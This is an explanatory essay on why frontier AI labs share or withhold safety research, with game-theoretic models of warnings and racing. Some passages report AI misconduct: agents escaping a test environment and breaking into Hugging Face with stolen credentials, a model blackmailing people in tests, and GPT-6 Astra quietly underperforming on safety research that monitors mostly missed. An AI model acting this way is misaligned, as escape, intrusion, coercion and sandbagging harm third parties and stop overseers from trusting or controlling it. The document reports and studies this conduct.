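The leading closed labs are nearer to one another in capability than to the open developers. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of one another. The models scored 155, 156 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, differences well within its margin of error. Labs can reach similar scores with different knowledge, so each of the three may have a method the others lack.

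### What a short lead does to secrecy

A lab gives up less by publishing a secret that would get out in a few months anyway. In the two-lab example, with a market worth 100 a month, A loses 6 a month when only it shares, until B would have found the discovery anyway. Publishing therefore costs A 72 if B would have taken a year, and 24 if B would have taken four months. If a paper also brings A recruits and goodwill worth 40, A publishes when its lead is four months and keeps quiet when it is a year.

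But the monthly loss of 6 depends on the better-informed lab taking 60 percent of sales. When labs are nearly level, a single method can decide which has the best model, and many customers may switch to it. If the better-informed lab takes 80 percent, sharing alone costs A 28 a month, or 112 over four months. The four-month secret is then worth more than the longer one was at 60 percent, and A does not share it.

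The labs' behaviour fits this second argument better. DeepMind tightened its rules and OpenAI narrowed access to its projects in 2025, when the best open models were only months behind. Labs have also hidden more of their models' reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation because it contains the steps as well as the answer. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Google and Anthropic at first let users read their models' reasoning, but in May 2025 Google replaced it with summaries and Anthropic began to summarise the longer passages.

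These decisions do not prove that short leads caused the secrecy, because the market also grew over the same period. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on generative AI more than tripled in 2025, and having more money at stake would have made labs more secretive even if their leads had stayed long.

The first argument still applies to methods that are no longer new. DeepMind's embargo lasts about as long as the leads AISI and Epoch AI measured for cybersecurity. On that schedule, a paper comes out about when a well-equipped follower could have caught up without it.

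## Is safety research shared more freely than capabilities research?

Frontier labs publish safety research more freely than capabilities research, partly as a matter of policy. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less overall, but that sharing safety research would become more important. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. But some safety research also improves a lab's products, which gives the lab the same commercial reason to keep it secret as any other discovery.

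### Reasons to share and reasons to withhold

An accident at one lab can hurt its competitors. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models. A slowdown would have held back Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI.

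The two-lab example can include this effect. A loses 6 when it alone shares a discovery that improves products. Suppose the discovery also makes models safer, and a serious accident at B would cost A 100 in lost customers and new regulation. A then benefits from sharing if doing so lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 6 percentage points. If the discovery makes models safer but no more attractive to customers, A loses no sales by sharing it, so even a tiny reduction in risk makes sharing worthwhile.

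A competitor's accident does not always hurt the rest of the industry, though. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let Waymo keep operating. A lab that expects only the responsible company to be blamed has less reason to help its rivals avoid mistakes.

Publishing safety work also builds trust. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with a variety of external testers. The ranking was not based on OpenAI explaining how it made its models safer.

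*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, gives reasons why a lab might withhold important safety work for commercial gain, a practice it calls safety hoarding. Businesses want reliable models, so a lab has reason to keep secret a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks. A lab that already has the techniques a future law will require could win customers while its rivals catch up. It might also hide a technique that it considers too expensive to use, because outsiders would ask why the technique was not in use. Labs also have reason to withhold research that describes a danger without a solution, because it brings bad publicity.

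One commenter on the essay objected that customers pay only for protection against everyday failures. A business will pay extra for a model that does not delete its files, but it gains almost nothing from a slightly lower risk of global catastrophe, since everyone else shares the benefit. The author replied that the two kinds of risk are hard to separate, because a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money and may also be a sign of much greater danger. The commenter accepted this, but added that a customer who did care about catastrophe would want its supplier to share safety methods with other labs. On this argument, labs have a commercial reason to withhold work on reliability, but much less reason to withhold work that deals only with catastrophic risk.

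### A safety method that helped create the chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) started as safety research and became part of what made language models sell. Its inventors wanted to train a machine towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer. It works as follows:

1. People compare two of the model's answers to the same question and choose the better one.
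2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, *r*. It predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)). An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88 percent.
3. The lab trains the original model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

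Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, published the method together in 2017, when they were using it on simulated robots and video games. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 and found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November.

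Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) taught models to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, so every lab that adopted it got a model that was both safer and easier to sell. The closed-door essay cites RLHF as an example of work that is hard to classify, and points to a 2023 review of its effects by Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors. Chatbots might well have arrived without RLHF, since a lab can also train a model on good answers written by people. The 2017 paper came out before any of the labs had a chatbot to sell, and a lab that discovered something equally useful today would have far more to lose by publishing it.

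Another commenter thought that dual-use research makes up much of the labs' safety work. Scalable oversight, for example, studies how people can supervise models whose work is too difficult to check unaided. A better way of judging difficult answers also gives a lab a better signal for training models to produce them. The commenter therefore doubted that labs would want to publish such work by default. The essay's author had no real answer, but suggested that a trusted intermediary might decide which details were safe to share.

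Dual use also limits how much a willing lab can share. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who study how to make models behave as intended should release their data, tests and checkpoints from the start, as other safety-critical fields require evidence that outsiders can review. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Releasing a late checkpoint of a closed frontier model would give away something close to the product.

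### What staff told the essay's author

The closed-door essay states confidently that frontier labs keep some safety research to themselves, but is much more tentative about why. It draws on conversations with four unnamed people, two who had left OpenAI and two at Anthropic, and on public remarks and press reports.

One of the former OpenAI employees, a policy researcher, said that approval to publish was increasingly hard to get, especially for a paper that presented a problem without a solution. The other, from the technical staff, said that the now-disbanded Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish, and that breakthroughs tend to spread informally anyway.

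Current and former OpenAI staff have also disagreed publicly about how much of its safety work is published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work relevant to existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) is published, though he added that he might be unusually willing to ignore pressure. Steven Adler, who had left, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. French-Owen and Gao may both be right, because the safety work French-Owen described was mainly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and political bias, rather than existential risk.

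An Anthropic staff member said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A second staff member told the author more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's value against the effort of writing it.

The author spoke to nobody at Google DeepMind and relied on the *Financial Times* report of its six-month embargo on "strategic" papers. That report is weak evidence about safety research in particular. In the same month, DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to making highly capable AI safe.

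Four conversations cannot establish how three large companies treat their research. The Anthropic employees had a reason to present their employer well, and one of their accounts was well over a year old when the essay appeared. The former OpenAI employees could only describe the company as it was before they left. The author calls parts of the essay speculative and thinks that ordinary causes probably explain most unpublished safety work:

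- Writing a good paper takes time that a team may need for the next model.
- A series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper, even if together they make a model much safer.
- Explaining how to get round the safeguards of a model already on sale would help people misuse it.
- An early result may cause a false alarm.
- Models learn from public text, so papers about AI misbehaviour could teach later models to expect it of themselves.

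Another commenter complained that news articles had vilified Claude after Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in tests, it sometimes blackmailed people or contacted the authorities about its users. Someone else thought Anthropic had presented reporting users as a feature, but a third person quoted Anthropic's own account of the model, which listed such conduct among "more concerning extremes". The publicity does not seem to have done Anthropic lasting harm, since it still publishes such findings and, by Menlo Ventures' estimate, leads the market for business access to models. But a manager at another company who saw the headlines might decide not to run the same tests, or not to publish the results.

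### Crash data at self-driving car companies

The essay's author points to self-driving cars as an industry in which companies already hoard safety knowledge. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues asked why these companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. In 2023 they recruited twelve people from twelve organisations through their own professional contacts and interviewed each for 50 to 90 minutes. Half worked for traditional carmakers or suppliers and half in specialised self-driving technology, and three had academic affiliations. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and sorted the results into themes.

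All twelve saw benefits in sharing. One said it was wasteful for rival companies to drive cars around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. The twelve also didn't consider privacy a serious obstacle, because companies already blur faces and some use stronger protections.

Their main objection was that the data would reveal how a company designs its cars. Crash records show which events the company considers dangerous, how its sensors and software work, and where its cars still fail. One interviewee's team had learned to search its recordings for a person lying on the ground, since a cyclist usually ends up there after a serious collision. A rival that received the sorted recordings would benefit from that insight without having to think of it. Interviewees also said that finding the right problem often took more time and money than solving it.

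Some companies withheld data because they had not yet worked out how to use it. They also worried about legal liability, since a recording might show a driver breaking the law or looking at a phone. The interviewees agreed that road safety was a public good, but they regarded their own companies' safety knowledge as private property. One compared the data to gold, because the first company to develop a solution reaches the market first.

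The study shows that engineers in a competitive industry can see the public benefit of sharing safety knowledge and still oppose it. The sample was small and the researchers chose it through their contacts, so the study does not show how common this attitude is. Most interviewees were engineers and researchers, but executives or lawyers may have the final say on what a company releases.

The comparison with AI works best for reliability. A self-driving car that crashes is a bad product, and companies generally cannot operate cars without a driver until they show that the cars are safe, so almost any safety improvement brings the car closer to sale. The closed-door essay notes that language models face no equivalent barrier. An AI lab can sell a model that sometimes deceives its testers, so research on deception has less immediate commercial value than research on crashes.

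The study is also about data, whereas the essay is mainly about research findings. An AI lab's closest equivalents to crash records are its logs of models failing in real use. There is some evidence that labs say less about models after release. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by five leading AI companies and six American universities, and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on models before their release. The companies may prefer not to reveal their customers' problems, but it is also easier to run a clean experiment on a model before millions of people are using it.

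### What the labs publish about safety

Some safety papers that labs published in 2026 are useful to competitors or embarrassing to the lab itself. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method that any developer could try. Training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the score but did not improve the models' behaviour in separate audits. Labs seldom reveal this kind of failed experiment in capabilities research.

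OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, a recent flagship model, sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. The company's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers did not find the exact cause. A customer could reasonably wonder whether the model might hold back on other work too, so OpenAI did not publish the paper to sell the model.

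Staff of rival labs also write safety papers together. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread while a model learns by trial and error. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as pursuing whatever earns a reward. A lab could contribute to this theory without revealing which tasks it uses to train its models.

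In an earlier paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, people from across the industry warned that developers might lose the ability to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Such a warning works better when rivals issue it together, because a lab that gives up a more efficient design to keep its models' reasoning readable will fall behind unless the others do the same.

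It is harder to say how much safety research each company publishes. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* examined about 2,300 safety papers and linked only about 600 to a safety organisation or funder that it tracked. The research training programme MATS led 48 papers, the Canadian institute Mila led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42, or about 7 percent of the 600. DeepMind was the only frontier lab in the top three. But the ranking depends on how credit is assigned, and the industry labs do much better if every paper with one of their researchers as an author counts.

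Different labs also publish in different places. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate safety's share of each lab's output by having an AI model classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title alone. It warns against comparing DeepMind directly with the other two labs because the DeepMind sample consists of papers rather than blog posts. Titles are also a poor guide to dual-use research. For example, the title of OpenAI's 2022 paper "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" could fit either safety or capabilities research.

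Like other counts of papers, these two leave out any research the labs withheld. If a lab publishes 40 safety papers and 20 on capabilities, it may be more open about safety, or it may do more safety work that is suitable for a paper.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Safety knowledge also leaves a lab through outside evaluators, who may see things the lab would never publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August. The next month, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the evaluators' requests.

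OpenAI then dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the public dispute that followed.

The three gave their account of their dismissal on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that she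 had been given access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. They also write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, that they followed the norms of the time, and that they did not leak a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They fear that their dismissal will deter colleagues from raising concerns or working with outsiders.

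OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It told NPR that each had done so repeatedly, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said its work required a high degree of trust. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators and supporting open discussion with them. The company said it remained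 committed to bringing evaluators in.

OpenAI has not published the details of the violations, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The dispute still shows why a lab may find it hard to share safety knowledge while protecting its methods. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. A researcher who explains why a new design would be harder to monitor has to reveal something about the design, which a competitor would like to know. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, but a cautious employer and a safety researcher could disagree in good faith about which details are sensitive.

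The labs kept cooperating after the dismissals. OpenAI staff co-wrote *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which came out two months later, although they may have done much of the work before October. A theory paper carries less risk than a conversation about an unreleased model, so its publication is weak evidence of whether employees now speak less freely to evaluators.

### Which safety work gets out

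How freely a lab shares safety research seems to depend mostly on what else the work would reveal or improve.

| Kind of safety work | What a rival would gain | What the labs appear to do |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, and experiments on how models misbehave | Little that improves a product | Publish often, sometimes together |
| Training that improves a model's conduct | A safer model, and perhaps a more saleable one | Publish some methods |
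| Ways to check difficult work or prevent cheating on tasks | A more capable and reliable model | Have strong reasons to withhold, but outsiders cannot measure how much they do |
| Records of failures in real use | Knowledge of the product's weaknesses | Publish selected cases and show some records to evaluators |
| Effects of a new design on monitoring | Clues to the design | Share cautiously, with disputes over what is sensitive |

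The first row shows the difference between safety and capabilities research most clearly. OpenAI has published an account of its own model doing poor work on purpose, but it will not state the size of its flagship models. Anthropic has published a way to improve Claude's conduct, along with an approach that failed, but has disclosed little about how it trains Claude to write code.

The difference is probably much smaller for methods that make models more reliable, though the evidence is weakest there, consisting of the labs' incentives, a few employees' accounts and the example of another industry. As businesses give AI agents longer tasks with less supervision, they will pay more for agents that do not cheat or exceed their instructions. Some safety research that a lab can now publish without losing much may then become too valuable to share.

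## Can a warning about a dangerous model speed up a rival?

A lab can keep its methods secret and still reveal how much progress it has made. It cannot prove that a model can break into computer systems until it has built one that can, so competitors may also learn from a safety warning that they are behind.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published later, states that the company had shown at the launch that the model could find and exploit such flaws autonomously.

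*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how OpenAI responded. A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives approved users access to its models for cybersecurity work. The following week, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Anthropic's presentation was "fear-based marketing".

The order of events does not show that Anthropic's warning caused OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI had already started its access programme in February, and most of the work behind its GPT-5.5 model's advance in cybersecurity that April must also have come before the warning. Even if OpenAI did speed up, it could have been reacting to the summary of Mythos Preview's test results that Anthropic published with the warning.

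There is better evidence that labs respond to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported in September that it had begun a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But the rumours were about mathematics and did not come with proof of a danger that might have made OpenAI more cautious.

### Two labs and a proven danger

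Ding models what a rival can infer from a warning alone. Lab A tests its AI model and may find proof of a dangerous capability. Lab A also knows whether it has reached an important technical milestone, but Lab B cannot see whether it has. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, but less advanced projects produce them too.

If A has proof of the danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders protect themselves and reveals nothing directly about the milestone. B then either keeps to its schedule or accelerates, perhaps by starting a training run early. Proof of the danger makes accelerating look riskier to B. But if B concludes from the warning that A is advanced, it has more to gain from catching up while customers are still undecided.

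The model has these quantities:

- *b* is what A gains from warning, through a lower risk of an accident and any outside reward.
- *K* is what A loses if B accelerates. An advanced lab has a valuable lead to lose, so its loss, *K*_H, is greater than a less advanced lab's, *K*_L.
- *C* is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning, for example to validate the result and remove details that would help an attacker. The actual cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *C*.
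- *q* is the probability that a lab with a dangerous finding is advanced.
- *u* is how probable B must think it is that A is advanced before accelerating pays.

Suppose *b* is 2, *K*_L is 1, *K*_H is 3, *C* is 6, *q* is 0.6 and *u* is 0.4. If B never accelerated, A would warn whenever the cost was below 2, so both types of lab would report a third of their dangerous findings. Advanced labs would then issue 60 percent of warnings, so B would do better to accelerate. If B always accelerated, an advanced lab would lose 3 by warning and gain only 2, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced lab, so B would have no reason to accelerate.

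B therefore accelerates after some warnings and not others, just often enough that 40 percent of warnings come from advanced labs. The probability is *b*/*b*†, where

*b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L)/(*q* − *u*)

In this case *b*† is 3 + 0.32/0.2, or 4.6, and B accelerates after a warning with probability 2/4.6, or about 0.43. A lab reports a share (*b* − 0.43*K*)/*C* of its dangerous findings, which is about 26 percent for less advanced labs and 12 percent for advanced ones. The advanced labs make most of the dangerous discoveries in this example but are less likely to report them.

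The formula applies when *q* is greater than *u* and *b* is below *b*†. If *q* is no greater than *u*, a warning never causes B to accelerate, because the proven danger outweighs what B learns about A's progress. If *b* is at least *b*†, B always accelerates.

### Paying labs to warn

A government might offer labs money or legal protection for publishing warnings. Suppose this raises *b* from 2 to 2.5. Less advanced labs then report 33 percent of their dangerous findings and advanced labs 14 percent. But B now accelerates after 54 percent of warnings, up from 43 percent.

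The reward leads more of the advanced labs to send warnings, which would make each warning a stronger sign of progress if B did not change its behaviour. But B responds by accelerating more often, which discourages some of those labs until advanced labs again send 40 percent of warnings. A 25 percent larger reward produces 25 percent more warnings, and each is 25 percent more likely to trigger acceleration, so acceleration becomes about 56 percent more common. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and what kind of labs sent them would see no change in quality and miss the faster race.

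Whether the warnings still make an accident less likely depends on how much the defenders can do to prevent one. In Ding's example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and B's acceleration raises it by 4, so a warning reduces risk on average as long as B accelerates less than three quarters of the time.

In that illustration, A loses 25 if an accident happens, so the protection that follows a warning is worth 0.75 to A. The rest of *b* must come from an outside reward. The table applies these figures to the example, and its last column gives the average change in accident risk after a dangerous finding, including cases where the lab stays silent.

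| Arrangement | Less advanced labs that report | Advanced labs that report | Warnings that trigger acceleration | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside reward (*b* = 0.75) | 10% | 4% | 16% | −0.15 |
| Reward of 1.25 (*b* = 2) | 26% | 12% | 43% | −0.22 |
| Reward of 1.75 (*b* = 2.5) | 33% | 14% | 54% | −0.18 |
| Reward of 1.25, with a confidential channel as well | 32% | 28% | 10% of public warnings | −0.70 |

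A moderate reward helps because, without one, A ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else. In this example the safest reward is about 1. Raising it further adds more risk through acceleration than it removes through extra warnings.

Ding shows that when labs get no outside reward for warning, voluntary warnings must lower the risk of an accident, because a lab that warns only to avoid an accident would not warn if it expected that to make one more likely. This reasoning fails if the lab also wants publicity or a subsidy, or if the warning protects the lab's own customers while speeding up a rival endangers other people.

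Without a reward, this example also has an outcome in which nobody warns, because B would take any warning as a sign that A was far ahead. Ding considers this outcome fragile because less advanced labs have the most to gain from warning, and B should expect that.

### Warning defenders without telling the rival

Suppose A can also report privately to defenders without B finding out. A private report reaches fewer of the people who need it, so in the table's last row it lowers accident risk by 1.8 points instead of 3. The private report is worth 1.7 to A, compared with 2 for a public warning.

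Less advanced labs still warn publicly, while advanced labs send about half their reports through the private channel. B accelerates after only 10 percent of public warnings, because if it did so more often, all the advanced labs would switch to the private channel and B would have no reason to accelerate. Advanced labs report more than twice as many of their dangerous findings as before, and the reduction in risk more than triples. The result depends on the private channel not leaking and on defenders being able to act without explaining publicly why.

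In this example, if every lab had to publish every dangerous finding, 60 percent of the reports would come from advanced labs, and B would always accelerate. Defenders would hear about every danger, but accident risk would rise by a point for each finding. Ding recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold compulsory confidential records of labs' tests, partly because the records would show which findings the labs had kept from the public.

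All the figures in these examples are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A rival may also learn more from a real warning than from Ding's, as happened when Anthropic published test results with its warning about Mythos Preview. But a lab that already makes full use of its chips and staff can't speed up much, whatever it learns.

### What should rivals know about each other's progress?

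Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013 report, published as a journal article in 2016) that a race is usually more dangerous when competitors know how far along the others are.

In their model, each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad it is for a team to lose to a rival, from 0 (the team does not mind) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

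When μ is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose full safety. A team that gave up one percentage point of safety would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But it already expects to win half the time, and those wins would carry one more point of disaster risk, so it would gain nothing.

Once teams know their own capability, weak teams have reason to take more risks. If every team also knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster, because it would lose the race if it were any more careful.

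| Two teams | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The lower row shows an exception. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with taking risks, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. It is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a real lab can hardly avoid knowing something about its own models.

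*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states racing to use a dangerous military technology. It finds that revealing capabilities can show states that they are far apart, which makes them compete less, or that they are close, which makes them compete harder. According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), making capabilities public reduces risk except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

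Armstrong and colleagues assume something close to that exception, because in their model the lab with even the smallest advantage wins the race. In Jensen and colleagues' model, by contrast, a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A lab with a performance of 51 against a rival's 49 wins 51 percent of the time, so neither gains much by giving up a little safety to pull ahead.

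Knowledge of rivals' capabilities can also help labs reach an agreement. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extended Armstrong and colleagues' model with a pledge that the winner will give away part of any enormous profit, which makes losing matter less. If teams pledge half the profit and consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, a leader ahead by 0.3, with enmity of 1, raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues found that making capabilities public often widened the range of pledges that teams would accept.

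### When labs hide their newest models

In September 2026, Amodei called for labs to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

In their model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and the firms can develop AI faster than that. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can avoid this risk by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. When the risk is moderate, each firm keeps to this pace because it expects that exceeding it would make the other start racing.

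Hidden models weaken that threat, as slow detection did in the repeated two-lab game, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Suppose racing raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. The outcome depends on the yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety:

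- Below 5 percent, the firms cannot sustain restraint, however quickly each sees what the other is doing.
- At 6 percent, they can sustain it if models stay hidden for no more than about ten months.
- At 7.5 percent, the limit is about 2.7 years.
- At 10 percent or more, they can sustain it however long models stay hidden.

These limits are realistic only if the rates used to calculate them are. If the rates for profits, discounting and danger were all five times as high, the limit of 2.7 years would fall to about six months. A short delay also doesn't guarantee restraint, because with any delay there is another equilibrium in which both firms race.

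Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. But faster news does not always help. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops development cannot start again, and each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If trust is moderate and news travels somewhat faster, each firm may prefer to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping becomes safe again only when news travels faster still. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes.

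### Which assumptions change the answer

Whether a warning speeds up a rival depends largely on whether the rival can still catch up. Ding assumes that it can, so news of A's progress makes B accelerate. If A's lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage B from investing. The leading American labs had almost equal scores on general tests in early 2026, which supports Ding's assumption for them. A small developer with a fraction of their computing power might give up.

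The value of a small lead also matters. AI companies with slightly weaker models still have many customers, so the market is closer to Jensen and colleagues' rule than to a race with a single winner. But some people at the labs expect a much larger prize for whoever first builds AI that can improve itself. A lab that believes this may behave as Armstrong and colleagues predict, even if the belief is wrong.

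The models also differ in what labs can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use news of a rival's position only to decide how much risk to take. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms watch each other over time and can respond to a broken promise, so information also helps them maintain restraint. A lab could support such restraint without revealing all its progress. For example, an evaluator might confirm that the lab has stayed within an agreed limit, which would tell rivals much less than a list of what its newest AI model can do.

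### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see a competitor's progress. They recruited participants online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, or both split it if they tied.

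Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the opening round.

The results supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of each player's attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns.

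The clearest pattern was imitation. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe. For a player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe, that would raise the probability to about 65 percent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In an analysis that adjusted for the player's opening move, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent when both players had just chosen Safe (*p* = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players who were further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

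The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again with new participants. Every player could also see the opponent's moves and progress, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding them would have made the race safer. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a serious AI accident could harm both labs. The result somewhat supports the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but it gives little support to Ding's assumption that a lab speeds up when it learns it is behind.

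### Telling the government and restricting the findings

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a choice like the one in Ding's model. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

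On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), made the first public announcement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) recounts that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. The conflicting warnings unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On 5 December, the labs confirmed that the discoveries were theirs and said they posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not name the affected algorithms.

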